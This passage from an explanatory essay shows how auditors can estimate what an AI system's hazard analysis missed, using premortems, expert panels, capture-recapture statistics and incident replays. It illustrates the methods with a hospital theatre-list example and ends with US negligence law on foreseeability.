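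The premortem's advantage may be smaller when the alternative is better than brainstorming. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. The number of reasons people gave did not differ significantly in an experiment with 72 participants, but the premortem produced more in one with 82. The two questions produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so an auditor with an extra ten minutes might as well ask both.

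Some of the benefit probably comes from giving people permission to speak. Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member said the algorithms would not run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

### A procedure for listing variables

An auditor can combine these findings in one exercise, which takes about half a day of each expert's time:

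1. The auditor writes a neutral description of the system, the losses and the scope, and leaves out the developer's list of causes.
2. Each expert writes down causes alone, for about 20 minutes.
3. The auditor tells the experts that the deployment has failed, and each writes how it happened. They then add at least one cause of a different kind from those already on their list.
4. The auditor merges duplicates and keeps the original wording and the names in a private file. Two entries are duplicates only if the same change to the hazard model would represent both.
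5. The experts see the merged list without names, add anything it brings to mind, and rate how much each variable could change the chance of a loss.
6. Only now does the auditor show them the developer's model and ask what is still missing from both.

In Klein's version, the project manager shares the first reason aloud. Anonymous lists are safer in an audit, because a junior nurse may not want to contradict a senior surgeon. The private file matters because the auditor can later use the overlap between separate lists to help estimate how many causes everyone missed. In step 5, the auditor should look at the highest rating as well as the average. If one person rates a cause 5 out of 5 and seven others rate it 1, that person may be the only one who has seen it happen.

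For the theatre-list system, the prompt in step 3 might read: "It is 1 December. Since the launch on 1 June, three patients have died while waiting for urgent operations. The software had no faults and the records were complete. What happened?" Suppose a surgeon who once worked with a points-based waiting list answers that colleagues learned to manipulate it. Surgeons enter an urgency code for each patient. After a few weeks they notice that patients with the top code get operations sooner, so some start giving that code to patients who could wait.

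The earlier analyses missed this problem. The STPA diagram didn't include surgeons, so its table had no row for assigning an urgency code. The problem also differs from departments grading urgency differently, because surgeons start inflating codes only after the system gives them a reason to. A trial before launch might therefore not show it.

Invented figures show how much it could matter. Suppose 40 patients are waiting for 10 places, and 8 of them are truly urgent. With honest codes, all 8 get a place. If surgeons give the top code to 12 of the other 32, there are 20 top-coded patients for 10 places. If the system can't tell them apart, an average of 4 truly urgent patients will miss out. Let G be 1 if other patients' inflated codes push an urgent patient too low, and 0 otherwise. The equation for a bad proposal then becomes

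P = max(R, M, C, G).

The auditor should also ask each expert when and how they first learned of a cause. The surgeon's answer, "at my last hospital, in 2019", shows that the knowledge existed before the cut-off date, but not that a reasonable developer would have had it. A different panel, with different instructions, should decide that.

### Elicitations on AI risk

Recent elicitations on AI risk mostly collect numerical estimates. The nonprofit SaferAI has published some of the most detailed ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot, used IDEA to turn scores on a set of hacking tasks into risk estimates. Murray and colleagues extended this into a general method. They break a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. They then ask experts, for example,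 how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could do.

The researchers, not the panel, decided what to model. Their categories of attacker, target and method gave 560 combinations, which they narrowed to a small set based on past incidents, plausibility and how AI might help an attacker. Cybersecurity experts then checked the selection. This approach is sensible for estimating known risks, but given the fault-tree study, the experts' approval is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

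In one of their tests, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and covered wrong numbers, not omissions. To test for omissions, they would have to delete a step from the attack and see whether the expert noticed.

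Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model that breaks a stage of an attack into specific steps will inevitably miss some routes, whereas an expert who estimates the whole stage can draw on experience of many. An auditor can use such whole-stage estimates to look for what a model missed. Before showing coordinators the developer's model, the auditor could ask them what share of urgent patients end up too low on an approved list. If they say 6% and the model implies 2%, the auditor can ask how the other 4% end up there. The gap may only reflect bad guesses, but it gives the panel something definite to explain.

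Finding enough experts is hard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied the method, reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Jackson and colleagues write that people who know both a risk domain and AI well are rarer still. They also report that no objective test exists for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

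### Language models as panel members

Because experts are scarce, several groups have tried using language models in their place. SaferAI's researchers needed thousands of estimates for the cyber models, so they wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. One human expert then checked all the values for plausibility, but this check was not designed to find causes missing from the models.

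Other tests give mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* cites a study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but were more positive. Another study it cites, in which AI helped identify risks in nuclear reactors, is closer to what an auditor needs. Jackson and colleagues report evidence that models favour situations well represented in their training data and that different models give conflicting answers. They also warn of circularity, since the model making the estimate may share its design with the system being assessed.

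Some of these faults matter less for lists than for probabilities, because the auditor can reject a silly suggestion in a minute, while a biased probability directly affects the result. Disagreement between models is even useful, because it makes the combined list longer. But five personas of one model are a poor substitute for five people, because they all draw on the same training data. As in an STPA, the auditor can pool suggestions from several models, preferably not the developer's own, but should add them only after the human experts have written theirs.

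A model trained after 1 June may suggest a cause because its training data included reports of an accident in August. The suggestion can still show that a variable was missing, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have thought of that variable before launch. The auditor should label every entry that came from a model and record the model's version.

### When experts miss the same things

The main weakness of any panel is that its members may have learned from the same teachers, employers and journals, in which case adding more of them helps much less than it seems. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of naming a certain cause. If six experts think independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their shared training left the cause out, so that none of them will name it. If it didn't, each has a 60% chance of naming it. Each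 expert still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all six miss it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁶, or just over 50%. With 20 such experts it is still 50%, compared with less than 0.1% if they were independent.

The most useful remedy is to choose people for their relationship to the system rather than their reputation. For the theatre list, that could mean a ward nurse, a laboratory technician, a booking clerk and a former patient as well as surgeons and engineers. Someone from another field with a similar problem may also help, such as a person who has run a school admissions scheme and has probably seen applicants learn how to improve their scores. The auditor should record each expert's training and past employers, and ask for the source of each cause they name. If three experts name a cause because they all read the same review article, they count as one source.

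The auditor can also ask about the kinds of cause that experts tend to overlook. Slovic and colleagues list six, including human error, slow cumulative effects, single events that disable several safeguards at once, and people's reactions to safety measures. They illustrate the last with flood defences, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. Surgeons who inflate urgency codes are reacting similarly to a new system. The auditor should use these prompts only after the experts have written their own lists, because the prompts could also steer them towards familiar answers.

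If the budget allows, the auditor can recruit two small panels with different backgrounds instead of one large one, and keep them apart until both have finished. Suppose eight surgeons and engineers list 30 causes, and four nurses and clerks list 12 more that the first panel accepts as relevant. The first panel's agreement would have been a poor reason to stop looking for causes, and the auditor should probably look for a third group, such as the staff who work in the operating theatres at night.

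## Estimating how much a hazard analysis has missed

When an auditor stops recruiting panels, some causes may still be missing. The auditor can use the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many, and can test the search on cases where the answer is already known. The estimates are rough, and the most common errors make a list look more complete than it is.

### Working from the overlap between two lists

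To estimate how many fish live in a pond, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the pond. Biologists call this capture-recapture, and the same reasoning works for lists of variables.

Suppose two teams search separately for variables that affect the theatre-list system. One lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team has therefore found 20 of the second team's 30 variables, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything there was to find, its 40 variables imply a total of 60. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number in common, the estimated total is

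N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 50 different variables (40 + 30 − 20), so both teams missed about 10. The first team's list is an estimated 67% complete (20 ÷ 30), and the second team's is an estimated 50% complete (20 ÷ 40). An auditor can use the developer's hazard model as one of the lists, as long as the team that writes the other list hasn't seen it.

The overlap depends partly on chance, even if every assumption holds. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5 here, so the true total could easily be between 50 and 70, and the number unseen between 0 and 20.

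### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation treats the teams as independent, meaning that a variable on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the teams have the same training. Suppose shared training raises the overlap from 20 to 25 while the lists stay the same length. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. The teams have now found 45 different variables, so only 3 seem to be missing, but if the real total is still 60, 15 are missing. The first team's estimated completeness rises from 67% to 83%, even though the two teams together have found fewer variables.

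Differences in how hard the variables are to find have the same effect, even if the teams never influence each other. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell's *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths* gives an example in which half of the deaths are certain to appear on each of two lists and the other half have a 50% chance of appearing on each. With 80 variables, each team would find the 40 easy ones and 20 of the 40 hard ones, for a total of 60. Both teams would find the 40 easy ones and 10 of the same hard ones, so they would have 50 in common. The estimate would be 60 × 60 / 50 = 72. Together the teams would have found 70, so 2 variables would seem to be missing when the true number is 10.

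The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of nurses and the other of software engineers, each may look where the other does not. Lists of 40 and 30 variables with only 12 in common would give an estimate of 100. The advice to recruit panels with different backgrounds is right for finding causes, but following it makes this estimate harder to interpret. An auditor who wants both could split the nurses and engineers evenly between two mixed teams for the estimate, then bring in people with other backgrounds to extend the list.

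Jewell and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot check whether two lists are independent using those lists alone. With a third list, the analyst can relax the independence assumption, but must always replace it with another that the data cannot test and that is usually harder to explain. They recommend starting with the estimate from each pair of lists and discussing how those two lists might depend on each other. They also suggest that publishing a lower bound, and perhaps an upper one, is sometimes better than publishing a single poorly founded figure. In an audit, the firm lower bound is the number of different variables the teams found, once someone has checked that each one is real.

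There may also be deaths that no list could ever record, and "no statistical cleverness can uncover such deaths". The painkiller that masks a symptom is a similar variable. Researchers discovered it a year after the hospital began using the system, so no team could have listed it on 1 June, and the total estimated from the overlap does not include it.

### Matching the entries: two contractors and one military system

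Somebody has to decide which entries mean the same thing before counting an overlap. Caseley, Guerra and Froome studied how this works in practice in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), using two contractors competing for a UK Ministry of Defence contract. Both were designing the same land vehicle equipment to the same user requirements and safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent almost the same time on three hazard-finding tasks (344 and 350 hours).

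An independent safety auditor compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor repeated the comparison at the end, without seeing the first results. The auditors sorted the entries into four groups: the same meaning in almost the same words, the same meaning in different words, one entry matching several, and no match.

Some pairs were harder to judge than they looked. One contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". Only the second wording covers the risk that loud equipment reveals a position to the enemy. One contractor's "human error" corresponded to three entries on the other's list: a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. Excessive vibration and poor ventilation each appeared on only one list, though they seem too obvious for a professional team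 to miss.

| | Halfway, with optional extras | Halfway, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated completeness of each list | 48–55% | 49–67% | 85–88% |

The extras were enhancements that the customer later abandoned, so the last two columns make the fairer comparison. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show the contractors' analyses maturing. They take it, together with earlier research, as a sign that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85% or 86% of hazards early in a project. The exercise was cheap, and it led the ministry's project team to tell the winning contractor about some possible omissions from its analysis.

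By the final estimate, the two contractors together missed less than one hazard, which is hard to believe. They used the same techniques under the same standard, so they probably missed some of the same hazards, which would lower the estimate. Part of the improvement may come from the change of auditor. The number of distinct hazards fell from 56 to 46 between the two comparisons, which could mean that the contractors had tidied their lists or the second auditor was more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. The contractors' designs also differed, so some unmatched hazards may have applied to only one design.

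The contractors sometimes listed a hazard under the same name but assessed it differently. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two of the other 12, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

Small matching errors can change the estimate considerably. If an auditor overlooks 4 of the 20 true matches in the theatre example, the estimated total rises from 60 to 75 and the number unseen from 10 to 21. Jewell and colleagues suggest giving each doubtful pair a probability of being a true match, then repeating the calculation many times, using those probabilities to decide at random which pairs match. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the matching adds. This method would suit hazard lists well, since two analysts often describe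 the same variable in completely different words.

### Testing the estimators on software defects

Software engineers have tested these estimators more thoroughly than safety engineers have, because they can use documents whose defects other people have since found. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used records of inspections of eight requirements documents by professionals at a NASA centre. They grouped the inspectors into every possible team of a given size, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists, and compared each estimate with the known total.

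The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough to use, and even the best one for teams of three had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the recommended estimators had a typical error of between 5% and 16%. These estimators accounted for some defects being harder to find than others, which improved accuracy more than accounting for differences in the inspectors' skill did.

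One of the recommended estimators is the jackknife. In its simplest version, let D be the number of different variables on all the lists, k the number of people, and f₁ the number of variables that only one person named. The estimated total is

N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k.

Suppose six experts write separate lists for the theatre system. They name 50 different variables, of which 18 appear on only one list. The estimated total is 50 + 18 × 5/6 = 65, so about 15 are missing. If many variables came from just one person, there are probably others that nobody named. The calculation takes a minute but requires each expert's original list, so an auditor cannot do it from a list that a group drew up together.

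Occasional extreme errors are harder to deal with than a steady bias. Some estimators, especially those devised by the statistician Anne Chao, had typical errors closer to zero but sometimes gave more than three times the true number. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) argue in a follow-up paper, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, that people will not trust an estimator that is usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong, because they can't tell which estimate is wrong. They added a method that ranks defects by how many inspectors found each, fits a curve and extends it to estimate the total. A rule for choosing between this method and capture-recapture avoided the extreme errors without losing accuracy, though they tested it on only four documents. Without such a rule, an auditor can still calculate several estimates and distrust the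 result if they differ widely.

Most audits will have two teams rather than five, which is the worst case for these estimators. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 situations, each with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections. Most of the six estimators they tried produced large errors, and some often gave no answer at all. They recommend a version by Chapman,

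N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which gives 59.5 for the theatre example and still works when the lists have nothing in common, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero. It tends to give too low a total, whereas one of Chao's estimators generally gave one that was too high.

El Emam and Laitenberger also argue that a poor estimate can still lead to a good decision. Suppose a document has 30 defects, two inspectors find 20, and the company requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low and implies that they found 83% of the defects, when they actually found 67%, but either figure is enough to pass.

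The bias does more harm when the inspectors have done badly. In one simulated situation, a third of the defects were much harder to find than the rest. The inspectors found about half of the defects on average, well below the required 70%, but Chapman's formula indicated a need for another inspection in only 37% of the runs. That is still better than never repeating an inspection, as most companies do. Because of this bias, an auditor with two similar teams has more reason to trust an estimate that favours more searching than one that favours stopping.

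### Comparing search methods

An auditor might hope to avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the method that finds the most. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* compared STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer asks how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

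The participants were 21 engineering and computing students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each method, they had two hours of training and two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The researchers counted the requirements, sorted them into types such as missing input or missing feedback, and recorded the time taken.

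| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, and the students found the methods about equally easy to use. STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but produced nearly twice as many requirements. These results are useful support for STPA because they come from people who did not invent it.

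But an auditor can't use it to judge how complete an STPA is. The researchers divided by the requirements that the students reported, so a requirement that every group missed had no effect on the scores. The three shares in the first column also add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers divided each method's count by the sum of all three without removing duplicates. If so, 44% is STPA's share of the reported requirements rather than its chance of finding any given requirement, and readers can't work out from it how much the methods overlapped.

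*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* has two other limits. The comparison used only nine group sessions by people with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers also took some of their requirement types from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, so the coverage score may favour STPA. These limits are a reason not to expect the same margins from professionals, though they don't make the ranking wrong.

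### Checking an analysis against a real plant

Building and running a machine or factory tests its hazard analysis more strictly. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) examines how complete a risk analysis proved during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) gives detailed figures for a Danish unit that used heat to separate methanol from another product.

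Taylor and colleagues define completeness in two ways, as the share of risk sources that the analysis found and as the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. If the theatre developer's list contains 50 of 60 variables and the missing 10 cause 40% of the late operations, the list is 83% complete by count but only 60% complete by loss. Capture-recapture can estimate only the first figure. Taylor and colleagues also measure discrimination, the share of suspected hazards that turn out to be real, because anyone can produce a long list by writing down every vague worry.

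The team first did a HAZOP from the drawings and found 35% of the roughly 200 significant hazards that somebody could have identified from them. They then went through each step of the operating procedure and asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. This raised the share found to 99%. Next, three people spent about 20 minutes on a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports and found one more hazard. Finally, a safety officer's inspections found the rest.

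Taylor and colleagues attribute the HAZOP's low score mainly to the team's limited information. The operating procedures were not yet available, so the team had little reason to consider that an operator might have left a valve open in the previous step. A second method that started from the procedures found many hazards the HAZOP had missed. This supports combining methods more than it supports rejecting HAZOP.

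Testing the finished plant revealed about twenty other hazards that could not have been found from the drawings. Counting these, the desk analyses were about 90% complete, and their discrimination was also about 90%. But Taylor and colleagues calculated completeness by assuming that all the hazards had now been found, so the completeness figure is an upper limit. They wrote immediately after the plant started up, and said that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had succeeded.

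Counting listed hazards can hide how much an analysis has missed. Just before the plant opened, a simple check of the equipment at its boundary showed that a single electrical fault could open the valve at the bottom of the heated vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had noted the problem earlier, but the entry was ambiguous, and several smaller safety changes had made the problem seem solved. An auditor looking only for the hazard's name would have marked it as present.

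Later figures on how much review teams miss vary widely. Researchers who go back to a plant's hazard study after an accident commonly find that it had predicted only about half of the important scenarios. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads such studies, reports that when a HAZOP follows good practice, the accidents that happen are already in its record. It attributes most omissions to clients who did not agree to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and says that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation. The institute has an interest in this explanation because it sells HAZOPs, but the explanation is consistent with the empty rows for unusual conditions that auditors find in other HAZOP records.

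### Replaying past incidents

An auditor usually can't wait several years for an AI system to have accidents, but can use reports of incidents with similar systems. In an incident replay, the auditor checks whether the developer's hazard model could have produced each reported scenario.

Suppose software at another hospital ranked a patient correctly on Friday, the patient got worse on Saturday, and nobody changed the list before Monday. When the auditor sets the developer's variables to match this case, the model gives no hazard, as it did for the patient who got worse on Wednesday. The model is therefore missing a variable.

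Suokas proposed a score for this kind of test in 1985. As Caseley and colleagues describe it, the score is the number of hazards found in both the analysis and accident reports, divided by the number found in the accident reports. Suokas's figure for HAZOP was 71%. If the theatre developer's model can reproduce 12 of 20 incidents, its score is 60%.

A replay can prove that a particular variable is missing with a single incident that the model can't represent, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. With 12 successes in 20, the model's success rate on similar incidents could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. Even 20 successes in 20 are compatible with a model that fails on about one incident in seven. These estimates also treat the reports as a random sample, which they are not, because people report the failures they notice. If a patient dies on a waiting list, for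 example, nobody may connect the death with the software. Systems with new abilities can also fail in unprecedented ways.

The developer may also have used the same reports to build its hazard model, in which case a high score shows only that it read them. The auditor should ask which incident collections the developer consulted and, if possible, replay incidents from other collections. Incidents after the cut-off date are useful because the developer cannot have used them. An earlier incident, particularly a well-publicised one, may still help show what the developer should have known.

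Hindsight can raise the score too. Someone who knows how an incident ended can easily say that the model "covers" it under a broad heading such as "human error". To prevent this, one person can translate the incident report into values for the developer's variables, stopping just before the harm, and give those values to a colleague who hasn't read the report. If the colleague calculates from them that no hazard arises, the model has failed to cover the incident.

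### Removing variables to see who notices

Developers often support a hazard model by saying that outside specialists reviewed it and found nothing missing. An auditor can test how reliable such a review is by removing some known variables from a copy of the model and asking reviewers what is missing. In the experiment with the diagram of reasons why a car might not start, most people, including experienced mechanics, failed this kind of test.

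The auditor can also use the results to estimate the number of real omissions. Suppose the auditor removes 10 variables from the model, and the reviewers restore 6 of them and name 9 relevant variables that were never in it. If the reviewers find real omissions as easily as planted ones, those 9 are 60% of the total, so there are 15 real omissions and 6 have not been found.

According to the 1997 study by Briand and colleagues, Mills introduced this calculation to software engineering in 1972, by planting artificial defects in programs before testing. Musa and others objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Planted omissions in a hazard model are probably also easier to find, because the auditor can only remove variables that somebody has already thought of. If the reviewers are only half as likely to find a real omission as a planted one, the 9 they found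 are 30% of the total, so there are 30 real omissions and 21 are still unseen. The first estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum.

The result depends heavily on which variables the auditor removes. If the auditor removes the coordinator's override (O), almost any reviewer will restore it, because the override button is on the screen. A harder and fairer test is to remove a variable that only one expert named during the elicitation, such as whether the system mistakes a partial set of laboratory results for a complete one. The auditor must also remove every trace of the variable, including its tests and safeguards, or a careful reviewer will notice a safeguard with no hazard attached.

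Some reviewers should receive the complete model without being told that it is complete. If they suggest as many additions as the reviewers whose copies have variables removed, the reviewers may be good at producing long lists rather than at noticing gaps. Reviewers will rarely use a removed variable's original name, so someone has to judge whether each suggestion matches one, as well as whether it is relevant. That person should not know which variables are missing from which copy.

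A poor result is more informative than a good one. If eight specialists restore only 2 of the 10 deleted variables, their failure to object to the developer's model is almost no evidence that it is complete. If they restore 9, they are clearly attentive and know the subject, but they could all still miss something that nobody in their profession has noticed. The auditor should number the altered copies and collect them all afterwards, because an engineer who mistakes one for the real hazard model could remove a safeguard that the hospital needs.

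## What negligence law expects a developer to foresee

When an auditor finds a missing variable, the developer may reply that nobody could have thought of it. Courts have heard similar replies from railways, tugboat owners and asbestos makers, and judge them mainly under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. An auditor can't order anyone to pay, but can use the courts' rules on what a careful person should have anticipated. The best-known lawsuits over injuries from AI are in the United States, where each state has its own version of these rules.

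### Where a missing variable fits in a claim

A person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care, breached it by being less careful than the law requires, and caused harm by doing so. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements rather than four because US courts divide causation in two. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach (factual causation) and that it is close enough to the risk the defendant created for liability to be fair (proximate causation).

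Suppose the family of the patient who got worse on Wednesday sues the developer of the theatre-list system. A judge decides whether the developer owed patients a duty. A jury then decides whether the developer failed to take enough care, which is called breach, and whether that failure caused the death. Failing to consider that a patient might get worse falls under breach because it concerns how the developer behaved. Jurors compare that behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done, given how likely an injury was, how severe it could be and what precautions were available. They should consider only what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

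An incomplete hazard model does not by itself make a developer liable for negligence. If a nurse had phoned the coordinator on Wednesday and the patient had lived unharmed, the family would have no claim, however careless the developer had been. Even after a death, it can be hard to prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a claimant who shows that a developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury.

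Here the family would have to show that a developer who had thought of worsening patients would have added an alert, and that the alert would have reached the coordinator in time. US courts often accept fairly weak evidence on this point when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which concerned an overdose of a prescribed drug, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. An auditor can make causation easier to assess by noting beside each omitted variable which precaution the developer would probably have taken if it had considered that variable.

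### Learned Hand's test

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

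B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

Juries rarely calculate anything. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. The formula is still useful for understanding omissions. A developer with no variable for worsening patients has in effect set P to zero for that cause, so every precaution against it looks like a waste of money. Before comparing costs, the auditor has to replace that zero with a realistic P, using only what people could have known on 1 June.

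The test also applies to the search for causes. Talking to a ward nurse for an hour is a precaution with a very small burden (B), and it would probably have revealed that patients get worse while they wait. But the developer might have needed a large clinical study to discover that a common painkiller masks a symptom, and it had no particular reason to study that drug.

Harm can be foreseeable without anyone being negligent. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. The club knew this could happen, because balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, but the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk. An auditor should expect to find that a hazard model omits some risks the developer could easily have foreseen but was entitled to leave out.

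Some scholars object to weighing injuries against costs in this way. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that physical harm is special because it takes away people's ability to act, and that the law should prevent it as far as is reasonably possible instead of relying on cost-benefit analysis. Under Keating's view, more omissions would count as unreasonable, especially where the precaution is expensive.

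### Common practice as evidence

A developer may also reply that its competitors leave out the same variable. Hand addressed this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but held that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) attributes the result to the low price of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo.

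They also argue that voluntary standards can have legal force, because a court may treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is plausible, but guidance to identify risks does little to establish whether a developer should have included a particular variable.

A developer's argument that it followed common practice is fairly weak for hazard models. The large AI companies' published frameworks do not describe a repeatable method of finding hazards, so it is hard to say what the common practice is. STPA and HAZOP have also been available for years, much as radio receivers were in 1928. Common practice can also count against a developer. If three competing theatre systems send an alert when a listed patient gets worse, the developer of a fourth will struggle to argue that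 nobody could have thought of including one.

### Special skill and the duty to investigate

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, jurors compare a defendant who has unusual knowledge with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge. A software company that employs a heart surgeon therefore can't ask to be judged as if it knew only about software.

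Professionals often face a different rule. In many states, expert witnesses tell the jury what doctors customarily do, and that custom sets the standard of care. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) notes that almost half the states have replaced this rule for doctors with ordinary reasonable care. Ramakrishnan cites proposals by Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi for a professional standard for AI developers. Such a standard would give auditors something definite to consult, but if it followed custom, the industry would set its own level of care, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do.

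Manufacturers also have a duty to look for dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker with asbestos disease, a US federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with research and test their products, and the greater the danger, the more testing they had to do. So not knowing about a problem is no defence if a test the developer should have run would have revealed it.

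*Borel* is easier than many AI cases because doctors had been writing about asbestos disease for decades. The case supports a duty to read what others have found and to test in proportion to the danger, but it gives little guidance on how to choose tests for a danger nobody has described. For the theatre developer, a proportionate search would at least include talking to the people who do the work and reading incident reports from similar systems.

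### One death described at four levels of detail

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. The table describes the same death in four ways, with some invented details.

| Description of the death | Could the developer have foreseen it by 1 June? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies because the approved list was wrong | Certainly |
| An urgent patient gets worse after approval, and nobody changes the list | Yes, as any surgeon could have said |
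| A nurse records the change on Wednesday, but the system sends no alert about lists already approved | Yes, if somebody had traced what happens to a new entry |
| The same happens while the only coordinator who would have noticed is at a training course | Not in that detail |

The family's lawyers will use the first description, and the developer's lawyers will use the last. Both are accurate, so the court cannot choose between them on evidence alone.

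US courts apply foreseeability differently at each stage of a negligence case. Abungu reports that when courts decide breach, they generally do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. At the proximate cause stage, the injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Jurors look more closely at what happened, and a claim can fail because the chain of events was too unexpected.

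Two scholars whose work Abungu builds on prefer the broader descriptions. Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly argues that negligence law can cope with opaque AI systems as long as the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. They argue that AI accidents usually cause familiar kinds of harm in surprising ways. However, Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu also cites, warn that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. A category can also be too broad. If "the system may make a mistake" is enough, every accident is foreseeable and the test no longer separates careful developers from careless ones.

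An auditor can sensibly describe the harm only as precisely as the precaution requires. An alert sent whenever a listed patient gets worse would have worked whether or not anyone was at a training course. The developer therefore needed to foresee only that patients get worse, so the second description is the right one.

Leaving out the painkiller was reasonable, but any developer could foresee that some patients would be placed too low for reasons nobody had identified. The developer might therefore be at fault for not guarding against that broader risk, for example by having a surgeon review patients who have waited unusually long.

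### Who decided that the cause was outside the system?

Developers partly determine what they can foresee when they decide what their system includes. Selbst and colleagues explain this through abstraction, which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, the designer of a coffee machine can define the input as ground coffee, which leaves grinding the beans to the user.

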